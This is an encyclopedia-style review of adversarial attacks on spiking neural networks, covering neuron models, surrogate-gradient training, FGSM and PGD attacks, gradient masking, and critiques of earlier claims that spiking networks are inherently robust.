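# Adversarial robustness of spiking neural networks and the effect of local learning rules

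## Spiking neurons, adversarial attacks and false robustness

A spiking neural network (SNN) is an artificial neural network whose neurons communicate in brief all-or-nothing pulses called spikes. Each neuron accumulates input over time and sends a spike when its total passes a threshold. An ordinary network instead passes continuous numbers from layer to layer. SNNs are closer to biology, but engineers want them mainly because they save energy. Spikes are rare, single-bit events, so a suitable chip moves little data.

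Adversarial robustness is a network's resistance to small input changes chosen to cause an error. Non-spiking image classifiers have very little of it unless they are specially trained. Several experiments have found that spiking networks are more robust, and that some training methods increase their robustness further. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attack is faulty, and the accuracy figures look the same in both cases.

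Local learning rules train a network without some of the non-local information that backpropagation needs, such as the transposed forward weights or an error passed back through every layer. Local learning and adversarial robustness both matter in practice for neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi and those of the SpiNNaker project, which imitate the brain's layout in hardware. Each processing element has direct access only to nearby variables, and fetching anything else takes memory and communication, so a chip that learns on the device is likely to use a local rule. Designers intend this hardware for robots, drones and nerve implants, which receive noisy and sometimes hostile input.

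### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most robustness experiments use the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron. The idea goes back to 1907, when Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg, timed the twitch, and concluded that a neuron behaves roughly like a resistor and a capacitor in a circuit. Simulations cut time into steps. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, give the update for one step as

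$$U[t] = \beta\,U[t-1] + W X[t] - \theta\,S[t-1]$$

$$S[t] = 1 \text{ if } U[t] > \theta, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $U$ is the membrane potential, $\beta$ the fraction of it carried over from one step to the next, $WX$ the weighted input, $\theta$ the threshold and $S$ the spike. The last term of the first line is the reset, which subtracts $\theta$ from the potential after a spike.

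*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) uses a decay of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9 for feedforward spiking networks trained with backpropagation on the standard image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). With this decay and a constant input $I$, a neuron's potential before any spike runs through $I$, $1.5I$, $1.75I$ and so on towards $2I$.

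| Constant input | Potential up to the first spike | Spikes in 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.62, 0.93 | 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 |
| 0.58 | 0.58, 0.87, 1.015 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 |
| 0.46 | 0.46, 0.69, 0.805, 0.863, 0.891, 0.906 | 6, 13 |
| 0.44 | tends to 0.88, below the threshold | none |

Lowering the input from 0.62 to 0.61 does not change the output. Lowering it to 0.58 moves every spike one step later. If the next layer only counts spikes over 15 steps, this shift makes no difference, since both inputs produce five. Over five steps, however, 0.62 produces two spikes and 0.58 produces one. A drop from 0.46 to 0.44, half the size of the drop from 0.62 to 0.58, removes the spikes altogether.

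So a small change may have no effect on the spikes, move one or delete one, depending mostly on how close the potential comes to the threshold. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that neurons whose potential sits near the threshold are a key factor limiting the robustness of whole networks.

Papers differ in the details of the neuron model, which matters when comparing their numbers. Wang and colleagues multiply the input by one minus the decay and reset the potential to zero after a spike. In their model, a constant input drives the potential towards the value of that input, so with a threshold of 0.9 none of the four inputs in the table would ever produce a spike.

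### Training through a step function

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Backpropagation finds the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight by multiplying derivatives from the output layer backwards. For a spiking neuron, one of these derivatives is that of the spike with respect to the potential. The spike function is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite or undefined. A single zero factor makes the whole product zero, so the weights behind that neuron get no training signal.

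The usual remedy is the surrogate gradient, which Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, explain at length. On the forward pass the neuron keeps its hard threshold and emits real spikes. On the backward pass, the derivative of a smooth function stands in for the derivative of the step. A common choice is the arctangent form, written here with $x = U - \theta$:

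$$g(x) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha x\right)^2\right]}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how sharp the function is. With $\alpha = 2$, a neuron whose potential is 0.46 below the threshold passes back a derivative of about 0.32. Raising $\alpha$ to 20 reduces this derivative to about 0.05 and increases the derivative at the threshold from 1 to 10. A sharper surrogate is closer to the real step, but its derivative is almost zero for neurons further from the threshold.

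Training seems fairly insensitive to the choice of surrogate gradient. Neftci and colleagues judged from the variety of functions in use that success does not depend crucially on the details, and Eshraghian and colleagues say they do not know why the arctangent works so well. The mathematical meaning of the surrogate gradient is less settled. Neftci and colleagues suggested treating it as the true gradient of a smoothed, "virtual" loss, but *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) found that, in general, no such loss exists. That paper studies training, but attacks on spiking networks usually follow the same surrogate gradient, so there may be no smooth loss that they are increasing.

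There is also time to deal with. A neuron's potential depends on its own past, so the error must travel backwards through the time steps as well as the layers. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) handles this by "unrolling" the network. It treats each time step as a separate copy of the network, with the same weights in every copy, and runs ordinary backpropagation through the whole chain:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t \sum_{s \le t} \frac{\partial L[t]}{\partial W[s]}$$

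where $W[s]$ is the weight as used at step $s$. Each step back in time along the neuron's own potential multiplies the gradient by $\beta$. With a decay of 0.5, an influence from ten steps earlier shrinks to less than a thousandth. The method also has to store every neuron's state at every step until the backward pass, so memory grows with the number of neurons times the number of steps. That is a heavy load for a small chip.

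An attacker can use almost the same calculation. In training, the last factor is the derivative of the potential with respect to a weight, which is the input $X$. In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the input changes, so the last factor is the derivative of the potential with respect to $X$, which is the weight $W$. To get the correct gradient, the attacker therefore has to backpropagate through the network's forward weights to the pixels.

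### How images become spikes

An image has no time dimension, so it can be presented to a spiking network in several ways. In direct coding, the network receives the same pixel values at every time step, and the first layer produces the spikes. In rate coding, often called Poisson coding when the spikes are random, a pixel's brightness sets the probability of a spike at each step, so bright pixels fire often. Time-to-first-spike coding gives each pixel at most one spike, which comes early if the pixel is bright and late or never if it is dark. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that any conversion of ordinary data into spikes loses information, and have found that rate codes hurt accuracy less than timing codes.

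The choice of coding also affects an attack. Direct coding passes a change in a pixel straight to the first layer. Poisson coding gives a different spike train on every presentation, so a gradient from a single run is partly noise. Time-to-first-spike coding rounds brightness to a time step, so a small enough change can disappear. The network's answer may be the output neuron that spikes most or the one that spikes first, and the worked example showed that these two readings can respond differently to a one-step delay.

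Event cameras, also called dynamic vision sensors (DVS), avoid the conversion. Each pixel independently outputs an event when its brightness changes and nothing otherwise. Commercial models have a time resolution of about a microsecond. The usual benchmark is DVS Gesture, which contains recordings of 29 people making 11 hand gestures under three kinds of lighting.

### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

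The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible change to a test image could change a network's prediction arbitrarily. The standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, pairs a picture of a panda that a classifier labels correctly with one that looks identical to a human but gets a different label.

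Researchers define "small" with a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$. In the most common version, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$ on a scale from 0 to 1. Since digital images usually have 256 brightness levels, researchers write budgets as fractions of 255. A typical budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to the way they add up when a neuron sums its weighted inputs. If a neuron has $n$ inputs whose weights have average magnitude $m$, and the attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget per pixel stays the same. With 100 inputs, an average weight magnitude of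 0.05 and a budget of 8/255, the sum can move by about 0.16. A decrease of that size lowers the input of the neuron in the table from 0.62 to about 0.46 and delays its first spike from step 2 to step 6.

The same reasoning gave them an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The attacker computes how the loss on the true label $y$ changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, mostly with high confidence. Random noise is much less damaging because its effects on the loss mostly cancel across pixels.

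FGSM takes one step and assumes that the gradient at the starting image holds all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that assumption by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\right)\right)$$

In this formula $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel outside the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better. However, their evidence came from non-spiking networks, where the gradient describes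 the function the network actually computes.

Both attacks also serve as a defence. Adversarial training means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to classify them correctly. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(w, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. With FGSM as the inner attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD, Mądry and colleagues reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. The method depends on the strength of the inner attack, because a network trained on weak adversarial examples learns to resist those but not necessarily stronger ones.

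### What the attacker knows and what researchers count

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on one in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* because without it, no experiment could show a robustness claim to be false. The attacker may want any wrong answer or a particular one. The capability is usually the budget, but a per-pixel limit doesn't suit every input. For binary inputs, such as spikes, it can make more sense to limit how many values the attacker may flip.

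Attacks are either white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker has the complete network, including its weights. Definitions of a black-box attacker, who lacks this full access, vary between papers. In some, the attacker can query the network, and in Lin and Sengupta's, the attacker knows the architecture. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

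Attackers who lack the weights commonly use a transfer attack, in which they craft adversarial examples on one network and use them on another. This works surprisingly often. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested their original network on examples made with their adversarially trained one, it misclassified 40.9% of them. Transfer attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attack.

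Papers report the damage in three ways. Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked images that the network still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacks that cause an error, usually counted over images that the network got right beforehand. Relative accuracy loss, which Lin and Sengupta use, divides the drop by the starting point:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{adversarial accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy}} \times 100\%$$

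Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified images. Dividing the accuracy lost under attack by clean accuracy can make a poor network look robust. Two of the spiking networks in Lin and Sengupta had clean accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 74.5% (trained with BPTT) and 63.2% (trained with a local rule). If an attack reduced both to 30%, the relative losses would be about 60% and 53%, and the locally trained network would look more robust even though the two were equally accurate under attack. Local rules usually reduce clean accuracy somewhat, so relative loss can overstate their robustness.

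For non-spiking networks, *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters for the user to tune, as the widely accepted test of robustness. The public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank 98 models on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Because the attack is fixed, evaluators can't make the easy mistake of choosing weak settings.

### Gradient masking

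Lowering the input of the earlier neuron from 0.46 to 0.44 would silence it completely, but FGSM would miss this change if the attacker used the true derivative of the neuron's output instead of a surrogate. The true derivative is zero, and so is its sign, so FGSM adds nothing and returns the original image. The measured adversarial accuracy then equals the clean accuracy at every perturbation budget.

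This is an extreme case of gradient masking: apparent robustness that arises because the attacker's gradient is missing or wrong. The adversarial examples are still there, and only this particular way of looking for them has failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gave the subject its standard treatment. They use "obfuscated gradients" for a special case, in which the design of a defence necessarily causes the masking, though later papers often use the two terms for the same thing. They sort obfuscated gradients into three categories:

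- **Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect gradients. They come from operations that have no derivative, from numerical instability, or from operations that do have a derivative but where following it does not raise the loss overall.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from randomness, either in the network or in a transformation of its input. A gradient from a single random draw is then a poor estimate of the true one.
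- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** come from very deep computation, often a loop that feeds its output back in as input, which leaves a gradient too large or too small to use.

Athalye and colleagues did not study spiking networks, but such a network could have all three gradient problems. The threshold shatters the gradient, Poisson coding makes it stochastic, and many time steps with a strong decay can make it vanish. These problems come with the neuron model and don't require any intent to deceive.

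Athalye and colleagues developed a counter-attack for each category. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For exploding and vanishing gradients, the attacker changes variables to avoid differentiating through the loop. For shattered gradients, the attacker uses Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the network unchanged on the forward pass and replaces the problematic part with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This is the same method as the surrogate gradient, and both are related to the older straight-through estimator. A surrogate-gradient attack on a spiking network is therefore already a kind of BPDA, but it is unclear whether the approximation is good enough.

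In 2018, the machine learning conference ICLR accepted nine defences with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, reducing several to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

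Some warning signs can reveal masking without a new attack. One is a one-step attack, such as FGSM, that does more damage than an iterative one, such as PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it should do more damage, and if it does less, it has probably got stuck following bad gradients. Another sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack. A white-box attacker could always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so knowing them should never make the attack weaker. Random sampling that finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed also suggests masking.

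A larger budget should always help the attacker, and an attack with an unlimited budget should succeed every time, because it can replace the image with a picture of something else. If accuracy stays high at an unlimited budget, the attack is broken. Carlini and colleagues describe a version of this check that needs no experiment. At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. On a task with ten equally common classes, a reported accuracy well above 10% at that budget must therefore be wrong.

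They add a test for attacks that stop too early, which involves doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. They report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, whereas Lin and Sengupta ran PGD for three. A careful attack can still work with few steps, but its results are more open to doubt.

Athalye and colleagues warn that the signs may not cover every case of masking, so a defence that passes these tests may still be masking its gradients. A gradient that is only partly wrong is hard to detect because it still points uphill more often than not. PGD then beats FGSM and larger budgets do more damage, as expected, even though an attack using a better gradient would do far more. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence after considering why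 the existing attacks might be failing on it.

Some local learning rules raise this problem because they send errors backwards through fixed random matrices. An attacker who reuses that backward path gets an input gradient that has little to do with what the network computes. Lin and Sengupta argue that this kind of masking lies outside the three categories, which is debatable, since the definition of shattered gradients already includes incorrect gradients. But it does differ from the masking in the defences of 2018, where the obstacle to the attacker was part of the network itself. A network that learned through random matrices does not use them to classify an image, so a white-box attacker, who has the forward weights, can ignore them.

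## Early experiments that found spiking networks harder to attack

The claim that spiking networks are inherently robust comes mainly from two papers by a group at Purdue University. *A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) compared a non-spiking version of VGG-9, a convolutional network with nine layers of weights, with two spiking versions on CIFAR-10. The non-spiking version had a clean accuracy of 89.5%.

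The group made one spiking version by conversion, copying the weights of a trained non-spiking network into a spiking one and setting each layer's threshold so that the firing rates would match the original activations. Conversion relies on integrate-and-fire (IF) neurons, which are LIF neurons without the leak. The converted network reached 85.6% in 2,000 time steps. The group trained the other version directly, with backpropagation through LIF neurons, and it reached 87.1% in 70 steps. Both received Poisson-coded images.

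Under white-box attack, the spiking networks mostly did worse than the non-spiking network. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy by 27.8 percentage points in the non-spiking network, 35.5 in the directly trained spiking network and 43.5 in the converted one. Under black-box attack, all three networks faced the same images, generated using a separately trained network. The spiking networks then lost less accuracy than the non-spiking one, whether or not the source network was spiking. Sharmin and colleagues conjectured that the randomness of spike timing explained this advantage.

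### The conversion-based attack

The white-box figures depend on how the group got a gradient out of a spiking network. Their method, the conversion-based attack, avoids spikes altogether:

1. Build a non-spiking network with the same layers and copy the spiking network's weights into it.
2. Turn the image into Poisson spike trains and average them over time, which gives a slightly noisy version of the image.
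3. Run FGSM on the non-spiking copy, starting from that version.
4. Show the result to the spiking network.

The copy uses the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This approximates an IF neuron well over a long run. With a threshold of 0.9 and a constant input of 0.44, an IF neuron fires on about 49% of steps, and its rate rises in proportion to the input. The leaky neuron from the earlier table never fires at 0.44, but the ReLU in the copy still outputs 0.44. Later layers of the copy then receive signals that don't exist in the spiking network, so the attacker computes the gradient of a different function.

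So the attack fits a converted network better than a leaky, directly trained one, which could explain part of the gap between 43.5 and 35.5 points. When both spiking networks were tested on images crafted on an ordinary network at 16/255, their accuracy losses were within about one point of each other.

*SNN-RAT* (Ding, Bu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the choice of gradient approximation matters. Under a PGD attack at 8/255, a spiking VGG-11 kept 37.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the gradients came from a non-spiking copy (a conversion-based attack), and 0.04% when they came from BPTT with a surrogate gradient. They attribute the gap to the conversion-based attack replacing the neuron on both the forward and backward passes, whereas BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged. Their network used direct coding and eight time steps, so the size of the gap may not carry over to the 2019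 networks. But if the 2019 attack was weak, those spiking networks were even more vulnerable than the reported figures suggest.

### The 2020 sequel

In *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020) switched to surrogate gradients. To pass gradients through the Poisson encoder, they treated the time-averaged spike train as the input. They again compared a non-spiking network with a converted one, which now used 2,500 time steps. The third network was converted and then fine-tuned with surrogate gradients to work with 100 or 200 time steps.

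The table gives accuracy in per cent at a budget of 8/255, in the order non-spiking / converted / fine-tuned. PGD took seven steps, and the black-box images came from a separately trained non-spiking network.

| Attack | VGG5, CIFAR-10 | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | VGG11, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 / 89.9 / 89.3 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 86.1 | 67.1 / 66.8 / 64.4 |
| White-box FGSM | 10.4 / 7.7 / 15.0 | 28.9 / 28.8 / 31.3 | 17.1 / 10.5 / 15.5 |
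| White-box PGD | 1.8 / 1.7 / 3.8 | 1.9 / 1.4 / 4.9 | 8.5 / 4.1 / 6.3 |
| Black-box FGSM | 18.9 / 19.3 / 21.5 | 56.7 / 56.8 / 56.8 | 21.2 / 21.4 / 21.4 |
| Black-box PGD | 9.3 / 9.6 / 16.0 | 41.5 / 41.6 / 46.5 | 15.6 / 15.8 / 16.5 |

The fine-tuned networks had the lowest clean accuracy, but under attack they had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, in every case except white-box attack on CIFAR-100, where the non-spiking network was more accurate. Their advantage was small, at most 6.7 points, under black-box PGD on VGG5. White-box PGD on CIFAR-10 left them with less than 5% accuracy, which is no protection in practice. The converted networks were about as vulnerable as the non-spiking ones, or more so, and Sharmin and colleagues concluded that spikes help only with the right training.

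One result in the 2020 sequel raises doubts about the surrogate gradient. In 2019, spiking networks had produced the stronger transfer attacks, but in 2020 the order reversed. FGSM images from a non-spiking VGG5 cut the fine-tuned spiking network's accuracy to 21.5%, while images from a second fine-tuned spiking network cut it only to 32.9%. One would expect the second spiking network to produce the stronger attack, since it was nearly identical to the target. A likely reason it didn't is that the surrogate gradient was a poor guide to what the network computes, in which case the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion*, make the related criticism that this paper and its successors ignored how much an attack's success depends on which surrogate the attacker picks.

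### Coarse and noisy inputs

Sharmin and colleagues attributed the greater robustness of spiking networks to their input coding and their neurons. Either feature could hinder every attacker or only those who use gradients.

Over $T$ time steps, the average of a Poisson-coded pixel can take only $T+1$ values, so fewer steps mean a coarser image. When the group cut the number of steps for a fine-tuned VGG5 from 150 to 50, its accuracy under black-box FGSM rose by about 5 points, while its clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.5%. Changing the number of steps made little difference to converted networks, which the group ran for 300 to 2,000 steps, because averaging over so many steps restores the original brightness.

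Fewer steps also mean more noise. For a mid-grey pixel, the standard deviation of the average is $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.07 at 50 steps and 0.01 at 2,000. At 50 steps, the noise on a single pixel is therefore more than twice the attacker's budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. But random noise mostly cancels across pixels, while adversarial changes add up, so the noise makes an attack harder to find more than it weakens one already found. Attackers can make the search easier by averaging over many runs.

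Later results fit this reading. Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, attacked two spiking VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, both with 16 time steps. With direct coding, surrogate-gradient FGSM succeeded on 85.3% of images and PGD on 99.4%. With Poisson coding, the rates were 55.0% and 51.9%. PGD succeeded less often than FGSM on the Poisson network, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. That network also had a lower clean accuracy, 86.7% against 93.0%. Mukhoty, Alquabeh and Gu (2025), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, name input noise as a key reason why rate-coded networks seem more robust than direct-coded ones. However, researchers have reported similar advantages for time-to-first-spike coding, which involves no such noise.

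Rounding differs from noise because no attacker can recover a change that rounding removes. Sharmin and colleagues found that rounding pixels to 2 bits instead of 4 raised a converted network's accuracy under black-box FGSM from about 21% to 28%. Two bits leave four brightness levels, each a third of the scale apart. Most changes of 8/255 disappear, but one that moves a pixel across a rounding boundary grows to a third of the scale. If brightness is spread evenly, about 9% of pixels are close enough to a boundary to cross it when pushed in the attacker's chosen direction. The average change is then about 0.03 of the scale, the same as without rounding. Rounding may therefore do little to hinder an attacker who knows the boundaries.

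The benefit of using few time steps seems to depend on how the input is coded. *HIRE-SNN* (2021) repeated the test on VGG11 and CIFAR-100 with direct coding, which keeps the pixels at full precision and adds no noise. Using fewer steps lowered clean accuracy and did not significantly improve accuracy under attack.

### Thresholds and leak

To test the effect of the neuron itself, Sharmin and colleagues passed a clean image and its adversarial version through a ReLU and through an LIF neuron, whose output they averaged over time. The distance between the two images was 0.6 at the input and after the ReLU, but 0.3 after the LIF neuron. The demonstration used one pair of images and no weights, so it doesn't show that thresholds halve every perturbation at every layer, which would be a defense no attacker could get around. A threshold can also enlarge a change, as when a drop from 0.46 to 0.44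 silenced the neuron in the earlier example, and attackers look for such changes. The threshold also has a derivative of zero, but this hinders only attackers who need gradients.

The argument from leak starts with the time a neuron takes to fire. If $r$ is the threshold divided by a constant input, a neuron with decay $\beta$ reaches the threshold after $n$ steps, where

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{\log \beta}{\log\left[1 - r(1-\beta)\right]}$$

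With an input one fifth of the threshold, a neuron takes about $n = 5.1$ time steps to fire at $\beta = 0.99$ and 6.6 at $\beta = 0.9$. At $\beta = 0.8$ it never fires. More leak means fewer spikes, and Sharmin and colleagues linked sparse spiking to robustness. Increasing the leak in a fine-tuned VGG5 by lowering $\beta$ to 0.95 raised its accuracy under black-box attack by 3 to 6 points. The attacks were generated on a non-spiking network, so gradient masking in the spiking network can't explain the gain.

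The protective effect of leak did not appear in a different set-up. Bu and colleagues trained spiking VGG-11 networks with direct coding and eight time steps. As leak increased, with $\beta$ falling from 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.5, the success rate of white-box FGSM rose from 86.3% to 89.9% and 91.7%. Black-box success also rose, from 68.0% to 73.4% and 77.8%. If leak filtered out weak perturbations, both rates should have fallen. Bu and colleagues also found no advantage for spiking networks at six leak settings over a non-spiking network with activations rounded to a few levels. Newer attacks, including one of their own, lower the estimates of robustness further.

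### Attacking the spikes directly

Event-camera data create another difficulty because the input consists of zeros and ones, so the attacker can't add a small number to it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, solved this with a "gradient-to-spike converter". It scales the size of each gradient entry to between 0 and 1 and uses the result as the probability of selecting that entry. For the selected entries it keeps only the sign, so that +1 adds a spike and −1 removes one. It then cancels impossible changes, such as adding a spike where one already exists. For ordinary images, the attack averages these changes over the time steps and applies the result to the pixels. It repeats the procedure up to 25 times.

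Often there was no gradient to convert, because these networks used a rectangular surrogate derivative, which is constant near the threshold and zero elsewhere. Out of 500 test inputs per dataset, the first gradient was zero at every entry for 103 CIFAR-10 images and 436 MNIST digits. A plain gradient attack would have stopped on these inputs, and an evaluator might have recorded 87% of the digits as safe. Liang and colleagues instead flipped each input entry with a small probability (they recommend 5%) and repeated this until a gradient appeared.

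Liang and colleagues found a second obstacle in networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded on only 47.8% of MNIST digits and 40.5% of CIFAR-10 images. They then raised the firing threshold of the second-to-last layer while crafting the images, and tested the images on the unchanged network. Success rose to about 100% on both datasets. The earlier attacks had failed because the original gradient did not lead to the adversarial examples that existed.

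Liang and colleagues concluded that spiking networks are more robust than non-spiking ones with the same architecture. Their attacks nearly always succeeded on both kinds, but needed larger perturbations on spiking networks. Adversarial examples crafted on non-spiking networks worked on spiking ones less than 12% of the time.

Both findings have other possible explanations. An attack can find a larger perturbation than the smallest one that would work, and the attack on the spiking networks, which used random selection and random flips, was probably less efficient than the standard one on the non-spiking networks. The poor transfer may have occurred because the attack stopped as soon as it fooled the source network, so its images had barely crossed that network's decision boundary. Sharmin and colleagues used a fixed perturbation budget, and their images transferred far better. In the abstract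 of the 2023 journal version, Liang and colleagues omitted the claim of greater robustness and mentioned only a comparison.

### A recent comparison on object detectors

All these experiments tested classifiers, which give one label per image. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) tested object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object. It compared four spiking detectors with the non-spiking detectors they derive from, on 1,000 images from the COCO dataset. The attack was white-box PGD with ten steps, designed to lower the detectors' total confidence. Accuracy was measured by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when boxes have the right place and label.

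Under attack with perturbations of 8/255, the mAP of the spiking detector EMS-YOLO fell by 92.0%, from 0.528 to 0.042. Its non-spiking reference, YOLOv3-tiny, started at 0.468 and fell by 95.9%, so spiking gave almost no protection in accuracy. YOLOv3-tiny lost 99.6% of its detections, while EMS-YOLO lost only 29.0%, though nearly all the boxes it still drew were wrong. The other three spiking detectors lost most of their detections, as non-spiking ones did. Kang and Baek note that EMS-YOLO is the only one of the four that meets all their conditions for running on a neuromorphic chip, but with a single such model they can't tell whether that explains why it failed differently.

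EMS-YOLO lost 75.4% of its detections under attack at 2/255 but only 29.0% at 8/255, so a monitor that counted detections would have rated it as more robust under the stronger attack. This pattern is a reason to suspect a faulty attack. With 100 steps and an adaptive step size, the attack removed 89.0% of detections, although mAP ended slightly higher, at 0.056. Kang and Baek argue against gradient masking, partly because images crafted on other detectors had little effect on EMS-YOLO, whereas masking often makes transfer attacks more effective than white-box ones. But poor transfer can't rule out a gradient that is only partly wrong. The ten-step attack was meant to suppress detections but left 71% of them in place, so the unusual failure may be largely due to the attack stopping too early.

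## Training spiking networks to resist attack

Without special training, spiking networks have almost no protection against a white-box attacker with a good gradient. In Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, seven-step PGD reduced the accuracy of WideResNet-16 (WRN-16), a network with shortcut connections between layers, to 0%. Since 2022, several groups have tried to train spiking networks to be robust, usually by combining adversarial training with a penalty added to the loss. All attacks described here use a perturbation budget of 8/255.

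### Limiting how much a layer can amplify

SNN-RAT, the method of Ding and colleagues, is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If every layer has a small one, a small change at the input can't grow into a large one at the output. For an ordinary layer with weights $W$, the constant is at most the largest singular value of the matrix, $\sigma_{\max}(W)$. Two spike patterns can differ only by −1, 0 or 1 at each neuron, so a spiking layer has fewer directions in which to stretch:

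$$\Lambda = \max_{s \in \{-1,0,1\}^n,\; s \neq 0} \frac{\|Ws\|_2}{\|s\|_2} \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(W)$$

Ding and colleagues offer this inequality as a reason why people think spiking networks are more robust. However, their full bound on the squared distance between two output spike trains has a second term, which doesn't shrink with the perturbation. For $N$ neurons, $T$ time steps, decay $\beta$ and threshold $\theta$, it is

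$$\Gamma = \frac{NT(T+1)}{\beta}\left[\frac{c}{\theta} + \left(\frac{c}{\theta}\right)^2\right]$$

where $c$ is at least the largest input that any neuron can receive in one step. A neuron can fire within $T$ steps only if $cT$ reaches $\theta$, and in that case $\Gamma$ is larger than $NT$. But $NT$ is already the largest squared distance that two spike trains can have. For any layer that can fire at all, the bound therefore allows every spike to change, even with no perturbation. It is a motivation for controlling the weights and not a guarantee.

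Özdenizci and Legenstein describe SNN-RAT as pushing the weight matrices towards orthogonality during training. An orthogonal matrix preserves the lengths of vectors, so it does not amplify perturbations. The method also uses adversarial training with single-step attacks, which take little compute. On CIFAR-10, it raised WRN-16's accuracy under seven-step PGD from 0% to 22.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%.

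The gain mostly disappeared under a stronger attack. Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, retrained SNN-RAT and attacked each image with many combinations of surrogate functions and gradient approximations. They counted the attack on an image as successful if any combination fooled the network. Ten steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, reduced WRN-16's accuracy to 2.2%.

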